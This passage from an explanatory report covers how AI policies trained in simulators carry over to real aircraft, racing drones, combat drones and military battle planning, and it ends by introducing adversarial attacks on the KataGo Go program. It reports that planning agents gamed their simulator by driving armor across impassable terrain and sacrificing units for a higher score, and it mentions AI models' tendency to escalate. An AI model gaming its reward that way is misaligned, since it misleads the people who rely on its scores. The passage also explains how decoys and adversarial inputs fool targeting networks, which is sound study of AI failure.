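Aircraft control is the skill that has clearly transferred. Agents trained in simulators flew a real F-16 through violent maneuvers, first alone and then close to another jet, and the safety pilots did not have to intervene in the 2023 dogfights. These flights used conventional flight-control software beneath the agent, a high minimum altitude and simulated weapons. Pilots were ready to take over, and engineers revised the software between flights.

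Tactical skill may have transferred as well, but the results that would show whether it did are secret. No public X-62A test has yet combined a close dogfight with a sensor that can lose track of the opponent.

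## Drones that learn in simulation: champion racers and combat conditions

The results of the X-62A's dogfights are secret, but researchers who race drones publish their lap times, crashes and training methods. Drone racing is therefore the best-measured case of a learned policy moving from a simulator to a real aircraft. Human pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a course of gates at up to 100 kilometers per hour, wearing headsets that show the view from an onboard camera. An autonomous drone has to fly the same course using only the sensors and computer it carries.

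Autonomous racing drones were slow for years. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at an annual robotics contest rose from 0.6 meters per second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. Three years later, a drone from the University of Zurich reached about 22 meters per second and beat human champions.

### How Swift flies

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe the Zurich system, Swift, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. In each race, Swift flew three laps of a 75-meter indoor course with seven square gates.

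Swift first estimates its position and speed. A tracking camera does this 100 times a second by combining its images with measurements of acceleration and rotation from motion sensors. Each estimate builds on the last, so small errors add up. Fast flight makes the errors worse because it blurs the images.

A neural network then detects the corners of the gates in the camera image. Swift has a map of the course, so it can calculate the drone's position from the corners. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses this position to correct the drift in the first estimate.

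The learned policy receives 31 numbers rather than an image. They describe the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and the previous command. The policy outputs four numbers, the total thrust and the speed of rotation around three axes, which are the same commands human pilots give. As on the X-62A, a conventional flight controller carries out the commands, here by setting the speed of each motor.

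In training, the policy earned reward for getting closer to the next gate, keeping the camera pointed at it and flying smoothly, and it lost five points for crashing. Pointing the camera at the gate helps indirectly, by making the position estimate more accurate. Training used 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

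A policy from this simulator alone performs poorly on the real drone. The simulated physics is slightly wrong, and the simulator supplies exact positions where the real drone has only estimates. To correct both, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system measured its exact position with external cameras. They compared these measurements with Swift's own estimates and with the simulator's predictions, and added the differences to the simulator:

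$$a = a_{\text{sim}} + a_{\text{res}}(s, c), \qquad o = s + \varepsilon(s)$$

Here a is the drone's acceleration, s is its true state and c is the commanded thrust. The correction a_res comes from the five recorded moments most similar to the current one. The observation o equals the true state plus a random error ε drawn from a statistical model. These errors change gradually, as real drift does. Errors that were independent from one moment to the next would largely cancel within a fraction of a second, but a position estimate that stays half a meter off for a second can steer the drone into a gate. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

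To find out how much the error models helped, the researchers compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a learned policy without error models, one that used domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four finished the course when the physics was simple and the observations were exact, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic physics, realistic observation errors or both, none of the three alternatives completed a lap. Swift finished in every setting and slowed only a little.

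The comparison somewhat favored Swift, because the simulated observation errors came from the same model that Swift had trained on. The researchers therefore gave the alternatives that model too. This helped the alternatives complete more of the course, but only Swift finished it reliably. The experiment is good evidence that error models help, but weaker evidence against domain randomization, which a team in the Netherlands later used to win a race in Abu Dhabi.

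### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Three champions practiced on the track for a week and then raced Swift. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. A drone evenly matched with the champions would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so these wins show only that Swift was roughly as good as they were. Its times are stronger evidence that it was faster. Swift flew the fastest race by half a second, and its laps were faster on average and varied less than the champions' laps.

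Some of Swift's advantage came from reaction time. It responded to what it sensed in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots take about 220. A drone flying at 22 meters per second covers 0.9 meters in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 meters in 220. The pilots' cameras, however, delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

Swift's sensing limited it more than its flying skill did. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that at the 2022 event in Zurich, drones that relied on motion capture were significantly faster than the human experts. With only onboard sensors, the drones could still win races, but the contest was much closer.

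Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower. It had no information about the other drone, so it could not avoid its opponent or, as the human pilots did, slow down when comfortably ahead. The rules let a pilot continue after a crash if the drone could still fly. People can recover even after hitting something at full speed, but Swift had not been trained to.

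Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different from its training images, for instance because the lighting has changed. They did not measure how large a change would cause a failure. They suggest training the gate detector and the error model in more varied conditions.

### The Abu Dhabi race, 2025

Swift's designers had built the drones and controlled the hall. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi where the organizers controlled both the hardware and the track, a difference TU Delft stresses in its announcement. The course had 11 gates with openings 1.5 meters wide. The organizers allowed no motion capture or precise measurement of the track, and each autonomous drone had a single forward-facing camera.

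Bahnam and colleagues, who built the Delft system, MonoRace, report that it beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and the results list no time for either opponent. They list no time for either drone in the final, so apparently neither completed the course. MonoRace won, but the human pilots apparently did not finish any of the three heats. Another autonomous team with the same equipment reached 43.2 kilometers per hour in the main time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). MonoRace reached about 100 kilometers per hour on the competition track, so much of its success came from its software.

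MonoRace's sensing was simpler than Swift's. Swift carried a tracking camera with two lenses that computed its own motion. MonoRace used one cheap camera, a network that marks the pixels belonging to gates, and equations that predict how the drone should move. The equations were essential because acceleration and vibration in hard turns exceeded the motion sensor's limit of 16 g, and the sensor then returned wrong values. These errors made the fastest policy for the time trial crash in two of its first four flights. The engineers made the drone switch to the predicted acceleration whenever the sensor's reading differed too much from it, and the next three flights all succeeded.

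The camera also failed. Its long cables bent under acceleration and touched other components, and electrical interference corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted because the software rejected gate positions that didn't fit the predicted motion. With 75 percent corrupted, it flew more than 25 meters without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

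MonoRace also used a new control method, in which the policy commands the four motors 500 times a second with no conventional controller in between. The network is tiny, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and runs on the drone's flight-control chip. Direct control let the drone fly closer to its physical limits, but it also removed a layer that smooths the commands. An early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated. The simulator's equations don't include heat, so training didn't penalize this behavior. The team compensated by adding a penalty to the reward for abrupt changes in motor commands, and left the simulator as it was.

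*Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, according to *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026). Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the policy, which trains on exact positions but flies on uncertain ones. *SkyDreamer* (2025), from the same laboratory, tries to remove this mismatch on the same type of drone by training a single system to turn camera images into motor commands without a separate position estimate.

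### A rematch and a crowded track

Minchan Kim, a human pilot from South Korea, won the next Abu Dhabi championship in January 2026. He beat an autonomous drone from the local Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, according to Dajani's *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The institute's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, in 12.032 seconds (DroneLife, *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance*, 2026). Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last heat, it clipped a gate and could not recover.

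Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the losing team, described limits very similar to those Kaufmann and colleagues had listed three years earlier. Her team's drone cannot continue after a crash, and lighting it has not trained for can affect its camera. Turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb its sensors enough to make it lose control. The team had included disturbances in training, but she said some problems become apparent only after a real race.

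A policy that flies well on its own can still crash into other drones. MonoRace could not detect other drones, and it hit a slower one in the 2025 race for four autonomous drones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) simulated races between four copies of a policy that had trained alone. All four took the same path, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent.

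Several policies trained together learned to avoid one another almost perfectly, but when each one raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 percent of the course on average. The best method resembled the league that Heron used for its dogfighting agent. Each policy trained against its own earlier versions and against policies from other training methods, in a simulator that included the downward wind from nearby drones. Completion rose to about 90 percent with four drones but was only 56 percent with eight.

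On a real track, these policies completed 92 percent of the course in three-drone races against Schaepper, who averaged 58 percent. But a motion-capture system gave each drone its own position and the relative positions and velocities of the others. The experiment shows that training can prepare a policy for other moving aircraft, but it did not test whether a drone could detect them with its own camera.

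### Four ways to narrow the gap

Racing teams have used four methods to bring the simulator and the drone closer together, and they usually combine them.

The most direct way to narrow the gap between the simulator and the real aircraft is to measure the aircraft and correct the simulator. Bahnam and colleagues removed the propellers from a drone, threw it spinning into the air and used its motion sensor to work out how its weight was distributed. Kaufmann and colleagues modeled how the battery's voltage drops under load, because a motor turns more slowly on a weak battery. Such measurements cost less than a crash, but they apply to one design in one condition, and a repair or a heavier payload can make them wrong. Engineers can also rarely take them on enemy equipment.

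Domain randomization accepts that some measurements will be wrong and maximizes the average score over many versions of the simulator:

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Here ξ stands for one set of simulator settings, such as lift, drag and motor delay, and p is the range from which training draws them. Training over this range makes the drone fly slower. Suppose a drone can accelerate sideways at 40 meters per second squared. At 20 meters per second, its turning radius is v²/a, or 10 meters. If its motors are 30 percent weaker, the radius grows to 14.3 meters and it may hit the gate. A policy that cannot detect the difference has to slow to 16.7 meters per second to make the 10-meter turn in both cases.

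The Delft team trained several policies, varying the simulator's settings by different amounts. The fastest policy finished in about 16 seconds after training that varied the drone's lift by only 15 percent. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and succeeded in 38 of 43 flights after training that varied nearly every setting by 50 percent. The slow policy's reward also limited its speed, so randomization explains only part of the difference. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes fell outside a 30 percent range around the simulator's standard values, but the drone still finished. Randomization can therefore protect against some errors larger than the designers expected, but it won't teach a policy to respond to something missing from every version of the simulator.

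Learned error models, the method behind Swift, correct the simulator without anyone having to explain the error. They require an exact record of the real flight, which for Swift came from motion capture. Each model applies to only one drone, one set of sensors and one track. In a situation unlike any in the recordings, the method still bases its correction on the five most similar moments, however different they are, so the correction may be meaningless.

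The fourth method is further training on real data. After Swift flew with its own sensors, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded new errors and trained the policy again. The lap time in simulation changed by only about 0.02 seconds, so the first 50 seconds of data had already supplied most of the benefit on that track. Real data can be most useful for vision, where simulators are weakest. For *Crazyflow* (2026), researchers scanned a room, turned the scan into a realistic 3D scene and trained a policy that steers by camera, all in under an hour and a half. The real drone then reached ten goals in a row. This method needs an up-to-date scan, which a lab can make whenever its room changes but an army may not have for the area its drones will fly over.

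Together, these methods have worked better for motion than for sensing. The Delft team's simulated completion times closely matched the real ones. Its simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator didn't properly represent the vision errors that sometimes caused real crashes.

### What a race course leaves out

Military interest in these results is growing. In *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, Bunker and Bunker (2026) call the 2025 Abu Dhabi win an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war. The American defense company Anduril started its own contest, the AI Grand Prix, in which entrants write software for identical drones. Semafor reported that the prize included a job at the company.

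Unlike teams in the earlier races, those in the AI Grand Prix did not know in advance exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that about 3,000 teams entered and 15 got through two rounds in a simulator to fly real drones in California. A team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at full speed and destroyed it on the frame of the first gate. A Czech team, whose drone found one gate at a time and flew through it carefully, finished ninth. These anecdotes suggest that much of the earlier racers' speed depended on having a map. Even in this contest, the organizers planned to hold the race indoors with consistent lighting.

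A combat drone has to know where it is and fly where it should (navigation), and it has to pick out the right object (targeting). It can fail at either one separately. None of these races tested a policy in battlefield conditions, but the way the racing systems work indicates where one would have trouble.

**Jammed satellite navigation.** Satellite signals are so weak by the time they reach the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out. Jamming would not have bothered Swift or MonoRace, which never used them, but both relied on gates of known size at known places to correct their drift. Without landmarks or satellites, a drone has to add up its own accelerations. If its sensor has a constant error b, the position error after t seconds is

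$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, b\, t^{2}$$

With an acceleration error of 0.05 meters per second squared, the drone is 2.5 meters off after ten seconds, 90 meters after a minute and more than two kilometers after five minutes. Tracking the ground with a camera slows this drift but works badly over water, fresh snow or a uniform field. False satellite signals can do more harm than missing ones. A filter like MonoRace's rejects a position that suddenly jumps, but it might accept one that an enemy shifts by a meter every second.

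**Lost radio links.** Many combat drones have a remote pilot, who loses control when an enemy jams the radio. This is a strong argument for running the policy on the drone. The founders of the Czech team told Brejlová that they first looked for ways to let pilots work far from the front, then concluded that it would be better to need no pilot. Jamming would still have stopped the *Crazyflow* drone at once, because it sent its camera images to a workstation and received its commands by radio. Losing the link also removes the person who could call off an attack. A policy trained on constant updates from other drones may also keep acting on the last message it received, long after the situation has changed.

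**Smoke and darkness.** Smoke hides landmarks and targets, but a drone can cross a small cloud by relying on its motion sensors, much as MonoRace kept flying when its images were bad. Darkness is harder to handle because it affects the whole flight. At night the drone may need an infrared camera, which shows heat instead of color. A network that learned to recognize trucks by their paint, windows and shadows then has to learn new features, and in infrared a truck with a cold engine looks different from one that has just stopped. The network may also give a wrong answer with high confidence, and then nothing prompts the rest of the system to slow down.

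Decoys such as inflatable tanks exploit the features a targeting network has learned and do not affect navigation. If every tank-shaped object in the training images was a real tank, the network could score perfectly on shape alone. It had no reason to learn that a real tank leaves tracks in mud and has a warm engine. Adding pictures of known decoys to the training set helps until the enemy builds a different kind. An opponent can also search systematically for inputs that make a particular network fail, as researchers have done with Go programs.

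**Damaged hardware.** MonoRace's camera sat on a flexible mount, and a crash or repair could change its angle. An error of two degrees shifts the apparent position of a gate 20 meters away by about 70 centimeters, almost half the width of its opening. The engineers corrected for this by flying the course with one of their slower, safer policies, comparing the gates in the images with their expected positions, and computing the camera's new angle. A drone hit by a fragment on the way to its target has no chance to fly a calibration lap. Training with varied motor strength may help it fly with a chipped propeller, but losing a propeller changes how the whole aircraft has to fly, and a policy that hasn't trained for that will probably crash.

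**Changing tactics.** In a drone race, opponents mostly try to fly fast, and the gates don't move. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their jammers, radio frequencies, camouflage and physical protection within weeks or months. A tank under a metal cage looks different from the tanks in older pictures, and it may need a different angle of attack. To keep up, somebody has to notice the change, collect examples and add them to the simulator or the training set, and the armed forces then have to test and approve the new version. These steps are a bigger obstacle than computing time, since Swift's policy trained in less than an hour.

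These problems can also occur together. Smoke matters more when jamming has blocked satellite navigation, and a damaged camera matters more at night. If designers randomize each condition separately, the drone may never train on the combinations.

### Synthetic images and half a million hours of video

Developers can produce some of the missing variety artificially. The Delft team trained its gate detector on 3,500 synthetic images and 500 real ones. Software cut out a picture of a gate, rotated and warped it, and pasted it onto photographs of warehouses, parking lots and empty halls. It then varied the colors and added noise and motion blur. Because the software had placed the gate, nobody had to mark its outline by hand.

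The same approach works for vehicles, and it can supply scenes that are rare or dangerous to photograph. A developer can render a tank in snow, at dusk and half hidden by trees, with every label correct. But the images contain only the camouflage, damage and weather that the developer thought to include. A network may also learn to recognize traces of the rendering, such as edges that are slightly too sharp, and then do worse on real photographs. Adding real images to the training set reduces this risk, but only testing on real images the network has never seen can show how much remains.

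Armed forces are also turning to recordings from combat. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American data-labeling company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models for autonomous targeting by drone swarms on 500,000 hours of video from the war. Thomas (2026) reported in July, in *Synthetic and federated training*, that armed forces increasingly consider learning from the battlefield in real time to keep up with new threats. In federated training, each unit's computer trains on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the neural network. This saves bandwidth and keeps the video on the unit's computer, but the computers still need an occasional connection.

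Real footage contains mud, glare, burned-out vehicles and improvised armor that a programmer might never think to include in a simulation. It should therefore improve recognition, the part of the job for which simulated images are least reliable.

Combat video is much less useful for learning to fly by trial and error, because a recording shows only what happened after the action the pilot took. A network can learn from it to copy the pilot, but not what would have happened if the drone had turned left instead. Swift's 50 seconds of data were so valuable because they included the drone's exact position at every moment. Half a million hours of combat video is 36 million times as long, but it normally has no such measurements, so it can't be used to find a navigation system's errors in the same way.

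Targeting networks also need accurate labels for what each picture shows, and often the labeler's only evidence is the picture itself. If a pilot attacked a good decoy and the labeler also took it for a tank, the network is trained to classify it as a tank. Both armies in Ukraine use the same types of Soviet-designed vehicles, so the right label may depend on which army was using the vehicle, which the video may not show.

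### Which flights leave a recording

Combat footage is also a biased sample of combat. Pilots point their cameras at what they consider important, so the recordings probably contain many targets and comparatively few empty fields, farm vehicles and civilians. A network trained and tested on them may raise far more false alarms over ordinary countryside than it did in testing. Pilots also don't fly in bad weather, so there is no footage from those days.

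Losses introduce another bias. A drone that the enemy jams or shoots down early leaves a short recording, or none if the video was stored on board. Let q be the share of missions that go to heavily defended areas. If these missions leave m₁ minutes of video on average and the others leave m₀, the share of footage from heavily defended areas is

$$q_{\text{video}} = \frac{q\, m_1}{q\, m_1 + (1-q)\, m_0}$$

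Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of missions go to heavily defended areas and produce two minutes of video each, while the others produce ten minutes each. Only 12 percent of the footage then comes from heavily defended areas. Suppose also that a network recognizes 90 percent of targets in lightly defended areas but only 40 percent in heavily defended ones, where camouflage and decoys are more common. Its success rate would be 84 percent in a test on randomly chosen footage, but 70 percent if every mission counted equally.

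More footage of the same kind would not change either number. Developers could correct the imbalance by giving each minute from a defended area five times the weight, but they would need records of every mission, including those that ended early. Weighting also assumes that the surviving minutes resemble the lost ones. The last seconds before a drone disappears may show the jamming, smoke or damage it should have trained for, and weighting cannot help if no drone sent back that footage. Developers then have to simulate those conditions or reproduce them on a test range, using whatever they can learn about the enemy's equipment.

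Much of the footage in a large archive is also out of date, because the archive takes years to build up and vehicles, defenses and tactics change in that time. Testing a network on randomly selected clips would hide this problem, because old clips would appear in both the training set and the test set. A fairer test is to train the network on everything up to a certain date and measure its performance on footage from the following weeks, which is closer to what it would face in use.

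## Battle planning learned in StarCraft II and wargames

Falco and Swift each controlled one aircraft, whereas a battle plan directs dozens of units for hours or days, and the staff who write it rarely know where all the enemy's units are. Players of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game from 2010, face a similar task. They build armies and fight in real time across a map, seeing only the ground near their own units (the "fog of war"). A game can last tens of thousands of time steps, so the benefit of a decision may appear only much later.

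Armed forces had tried to automate planning since at least the 1990s. According to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, the older programs worked well on the exact problem their engineers had described, but every new weapon or tactic required a long and expensive rewrite. A program that learned from experience might avoid these rewrites. DSIAC's *Air Force Considers Gaming-Developed Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning* (2019) reported that the Air Force Research Laboratory asked companies in November 2019 to help it apply learning methods to air battles.

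Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory wanted a simulator that ran faster than real time, ran on many computers at once, took commands from a program and represented weapons and terrain realistically. They found none that met all four requirements, so they adapted StarCraft II. DeepMind had already released software that lets a program play it.

### AlphaStar

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar became the first program to play the full game of StarCraft II at the highest competitive level. It learned to imitate people from hundreds of thousands of recorded games and then trained in a league of agents, an approach Heron later used for Falco. The league's main agents were trained to beat all the other agents. Agents called exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, so the main agents had to learn defenses.

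In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by five games to none. Many players thought the matches unfair. AlphaStar saw every revealed part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. On average, it gave fewer commands per minute than a professional, but during a fight it could control many units faster and more precisely than a person can. In January 2019, Komincz beat a version that had to use a camera. DeepMind then gave all its agents a camera view and capped them at 22 actions every five seconds. Under those limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players.

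This dispute matters for military planning because fast, exact control can win a StarCraft fight without a better plan, and no army steers each of its vehicles several times a second from headquarters.

Programs have since become much better at handling hidden information. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, beat a four-time world champion at Stratego by 15 games to one, with four draws. Stratego players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so Ataraxos uses a second neural network to estimate them. However, both players know which pieces each side starts with, while a military staff has no such list for an enemy's army.

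### An Army attack inside StarCraft II

The Army researchers built a scenario called TigerClaw. A Blue force has to cross a wadi, a desert riverbed with only a few crossing points, then destroy a Red force and take ground on the far side. The researchers drew a map of the area, replaced the game's units with military symbols and adjusted how the units moved and fought. The game's siege tank became an armor unit, and the Hellion, a fast buggy with a flamethrower, became mechanized infantry. The agent earned 10 points for each of its units that crossed the wadi and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated back across or died.

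A model-free agent trained in 8,000 battles against the game's built-in opponent and then fought 100 test battles. It scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, but the human fought only ten battles, and the agent had already trained against the opponent used in the test.

The team also rebuilt TigerClaw in OpSim, a simulator designed for military planning. The agent trained there on 212,000 battles in 44 hours, and the researchers compared it with an automatic commander that followed rules written by military experts. The agent lost 0.4 units per battle on average, against about 4 for the rule-based commander, and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, against 5.4. It fought with its most lethal units, the ones with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept the vulnerable ones back. These tactics are sensible, but some of the agent's advantage may come from having learned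 what works in OpSim, while the experts based their rules on doctrine for real battles.

### A language model drafts the plan

Two members of the team, Goecks and Waytowich, later tried a language model instead. In *COA-GPT* (2024), they gave GPT-4 Turbo the TigerClaw mission, a description of the terrain, a list of every unit and its position, and a few sentences of military doctrine. COA stands for "course of action", the military term for a candidate plan. The model returned a plan with a title, a short explanation and one order for each unit. Each order was either to move to a point, fighting any enemy met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy. A person could ask for changes in ordinary language. After the person approved the plan, software played it in StarCraft II and scored it.

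Blue had 16 units and Red had 17. Red's ground units moved to fixed defensive positions at the crossings and fired when Blue came into range. Its one air unit flew a fixed patrol. The researchers compared COA-GPT with four learning agents from earlier work and with a human expert, who played 15 times with a mouse and keyboard.

COA-GPT scored higher on average than all four older learning agents when it worked from text alone, without human feedback. With feedback, its best version came within 3.4 percent of the expert's average. It wrote each plan in seconds, while the best learning agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The expert also outscored the learning agents, but in 2021 an agent had slightly outscored a human. Whether a program beats people at TigerClaw may therefore depend on who is playing.

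The result is weaker than the averages make it look. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods did, probably because it gave each unit a single order at the start and could not react afterward. The human feedback consisted of two fixed instructions. One sent both of Blue's air units against Red's, and the other sent the scouts to one bridge and split most of the remaining force between Red's two artillery units. These instructions are tactical advice, so part of the improvement came from the people who wrote them. The researchers tested five plans per version and ran each ten times, but the game involves so little chance that repeating a plan adds little evidence.

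The model also received the exact position of every enemy unit. This removed the fog of war, one of the features that had attracted the Army to StarCraft II.

In a German project that simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, however, tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialized AI agents, according to Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026).

### What the rules put in place of war

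StarCraft II units never run out of fuel or ammunition, so a TigerClaw plan can send every tank across the map without a supply truck. OpSim tracks both and can rank plans by how much of each they use. But the agent's reward in OpSim counted only damage, losses and distance from the goal, so wasting fuel did not directly lower the reward. Wargames had this weakness long before AI. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (2026), Chretien, a retired Army officer who designed a board game about supply, writes that few wargames about military operations make logistics decisive.

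The game doesn't model morale either. A unit at a tenth of its health fights as well as a fresh one and never retreats without an order. In the 2021 experiments, Blue units didn't return fire unless the agent told them to. The units' obedience also depended on perfect communications. Goecks and Waytowich begin their paper with the problem of commanding forces whose radio links are weak or jammed, but in their test every order arrived immediately and intact.

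The published unit lists contain only soldiers and weapons, and the score has no term for civilians, so even if the map had a village, shelling it would not lower the score. The map has no weather, so rain never floods the wadi or grounds the aircraft.

The damage values are the least obvious substitution. The researchers took weapon ranges from public sources and speeds from the scenario's written orders, but they estimated damage and health, choosing values that would keep the fight challenging for both sides. This is reasonable in research on how agents learn, but values chosen for balance may not match the damage a real missile does to a tank.

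### A good plan under the wrong damage table

Suppose Blue has nine tank units and three infantry units and must cross a bridge guarded by a Red missile team. The scoring is TigerClaw's, and the other numbers are invented. In plan A, the tanks go first, and the missile team hits them ten times before they destroy it. A tank unit has 100 points of health and each hit removes d points, so Blue loses 10d/100 tank units. In plan B, the infantry go first and destroy the missile team while the tanks wait out of range. Blue loses all three infantry units, regardless of d.

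Blue earns 10 points for each survivor that crosses and 10 for the missile team, and pays 10 for each unit it loses. If it loses L of its 12 units, the score is

$$S = 10(12 - L) + 10 - 10L = 130 - 20L$$

| Damage per hit | Plan A: units lost | Plan A: score | Plan B: units lost | Plan B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the game) | 2 | 90 | 3 | 70 |
| 50 (reality) | 5 | 30 | 3 | 70 |

An agent that trains in the game learns plan A, but Blue would lose five of its nine tank units if it followed that plan on a real battlefield. An officer who read the plan beforehand might see nothing wrong, because leading with tanks is an ordinary tactic and the mistake is in the value of d, which does not appear in the plan.

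### The Mindgame tournament and the Air Force's wargames

In late 2026, the Marine Corps arranged a public contest between people and a planning AI. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that service members, government civilians and defense contractors could apply to play online against an AI from the company Strategy Robot, in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. According to the Marine Corps announcement, the AI uses game theory to adapt its plans during play instead of following a script. Players can also discuss their games afterward with a language model. The contest is scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, and no results had appeared by December 5.

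The tournament uses Command: Professional Edition. According to the vendor's description on the Marine Corps University website, it can simulate every military engagement since the Second World War. The software is much closer to a modern battle than a modified StarCraft II. Four months also give people far more time to find the AI's weaknesses than the F-16 pilot had in his five fights against Falco. But both sides play under the same rules and weapon values. If the software makes a carrier too easy to sink, the AI and the best human players will both learn to exploit that, and the results will show only which side exploited it better.

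A wargame takes the U.S. Air Force 12 to 18 months and is disconnected from its computer models, according to slides in the service's *WarMatrix*. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for software that could run wargames at up to 10,000 times real speed and use reinforcement learning to produce the adversary's behavior. At that speed, a day of war takes about nine seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* adds that the service wants an agent for "every entity" in the game, and AI that drafts courses of action for players to choose from and turns them into orders.

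WarMatrix, the system the Air Force has used so far, is more modest. It connects the service's existing models and uses AI to speed up the analysis. It debuted in a two-week wargame in Virginia. More than 150 people attended, and the players completed just over six 24-hour moves, according to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*.

On November 30, 2026, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that the Air Force would use AI for both the American side and the enemy. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, quotes him as saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for American forces. He suggested that AI versions of commanders and operators might help. These would have their own biases. The notes to a podcast by Schneider and McSpadden (2026), *War Games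 and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, refer to a tendency of AI models to escalate when the stakes are open-ended. A simulated Chinese commander with that tendency would give American planners the wrong expectations of how the enemy would behave.

### Can people check the plan?

Developers of these tools stress that they only advise. COA-GPT's plans need a commander's approval, and Air Force Reserve Command writes that WarMatrix keeps human judgment "central". This is a real safeguard, because a bad plan harms nobody until someone orders it, and a staff has far longer to study it than a safety pilot has to stop a dive. People can also catch errors that are visible on a map. In early TigerClaw experiments, the agent exploited a flaw in the simulator to drive armor across impassable terrain, a route any officer would have rejected. The researchers also found that their agents would sacrifice units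 for a higher final score, but a commander can refuse to do so. Planning without these tools also relies on simulation, since staffs have long tested their own plans in wargames that leave out supply and morale.

A reviewer can see what a plan orders but not why it scored well. COA-GPT shows the commander a map with arrows, a title and a summary. Its instructions require the language model to explain why each plan is feasible and its risks are acceptable, so even a bad plan comes with a justification. An experienced officer can judge much of this from training and history. But the promised advantage of these tools is that they find plans people would not have thought of. Officers have the least experience to draw on when judging those plans, so the simulator's score is the main evidence.

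Engineers measured Swift's sim-to-real gap with a few test flights, but no one can measure a battle plan's gap that way, because an army cannot fight the same battle three times to check plan A's score of 90 points. Exercises can test parts of a plan, such as how long a column takes to cross a bridge, but they use simulated weapons, and soldiers from the same army play the enemy.

Checking also takes people and time. In 2026, the Naval War College held its largest wargame ever, with more than 700 participants, and used detailed simulations to work out part of the fighting at sea. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that staff had to validate the models' outputs and resolve unexpected results between moves, and that the new tools increased the number of people needed. AI tools that helped with the analysis could struggle to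 recognize which of the players' decisions mattered. A system that plays a day of war in nine seconds would produce far more results than any staff could examine this way. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised a similar concern about AI targeting at a hearing in Washington in September.

Software can make the review easier by showing which assumptions a plan depends on. In the bridge example, the two plans score the same when each hit does 30 points of damage, and plan B is better above that. An officer cannot tell by looking whether plan A is worth 90 points, but a weapons specialist can probably say whether four hits would destroy a tank unit. Software that is fast enough to produce too many plans to read could also replay one plan under hundreds of damage values. This works only for quantities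 in the simulator. In TigerClaw, a reviewer could vary the damage from a missile, but there is no setting for soldiers who refuse to cross the bridge.

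## Superhuman Go programs beaten by simple tricks: what self-play leaves uncovered

A battle plan learned in a wargame can fail because the game has the wrong damage values or leaves out morale. In Go, neither the simulator nor the reward can be at fault, because a program trains under the exact rules it later plays by and is rewarded for winning, which is what its designers want. Yet in 2022, researchers found that a program far stronger than any human professional lost almost every game to an opponent that beginners can beat.

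KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy against it, which is a way of playing that makes one particular agent fail without being good in general. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) had already shown that such policies exist in simulated contests between robots. Those robots performed worse than people do, so they might have been vulnerable only because they were not very good yet. Attacking KataGo tested whether a superhuman agent would be less vulnerable.

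### What the attacker had and what the attack cost

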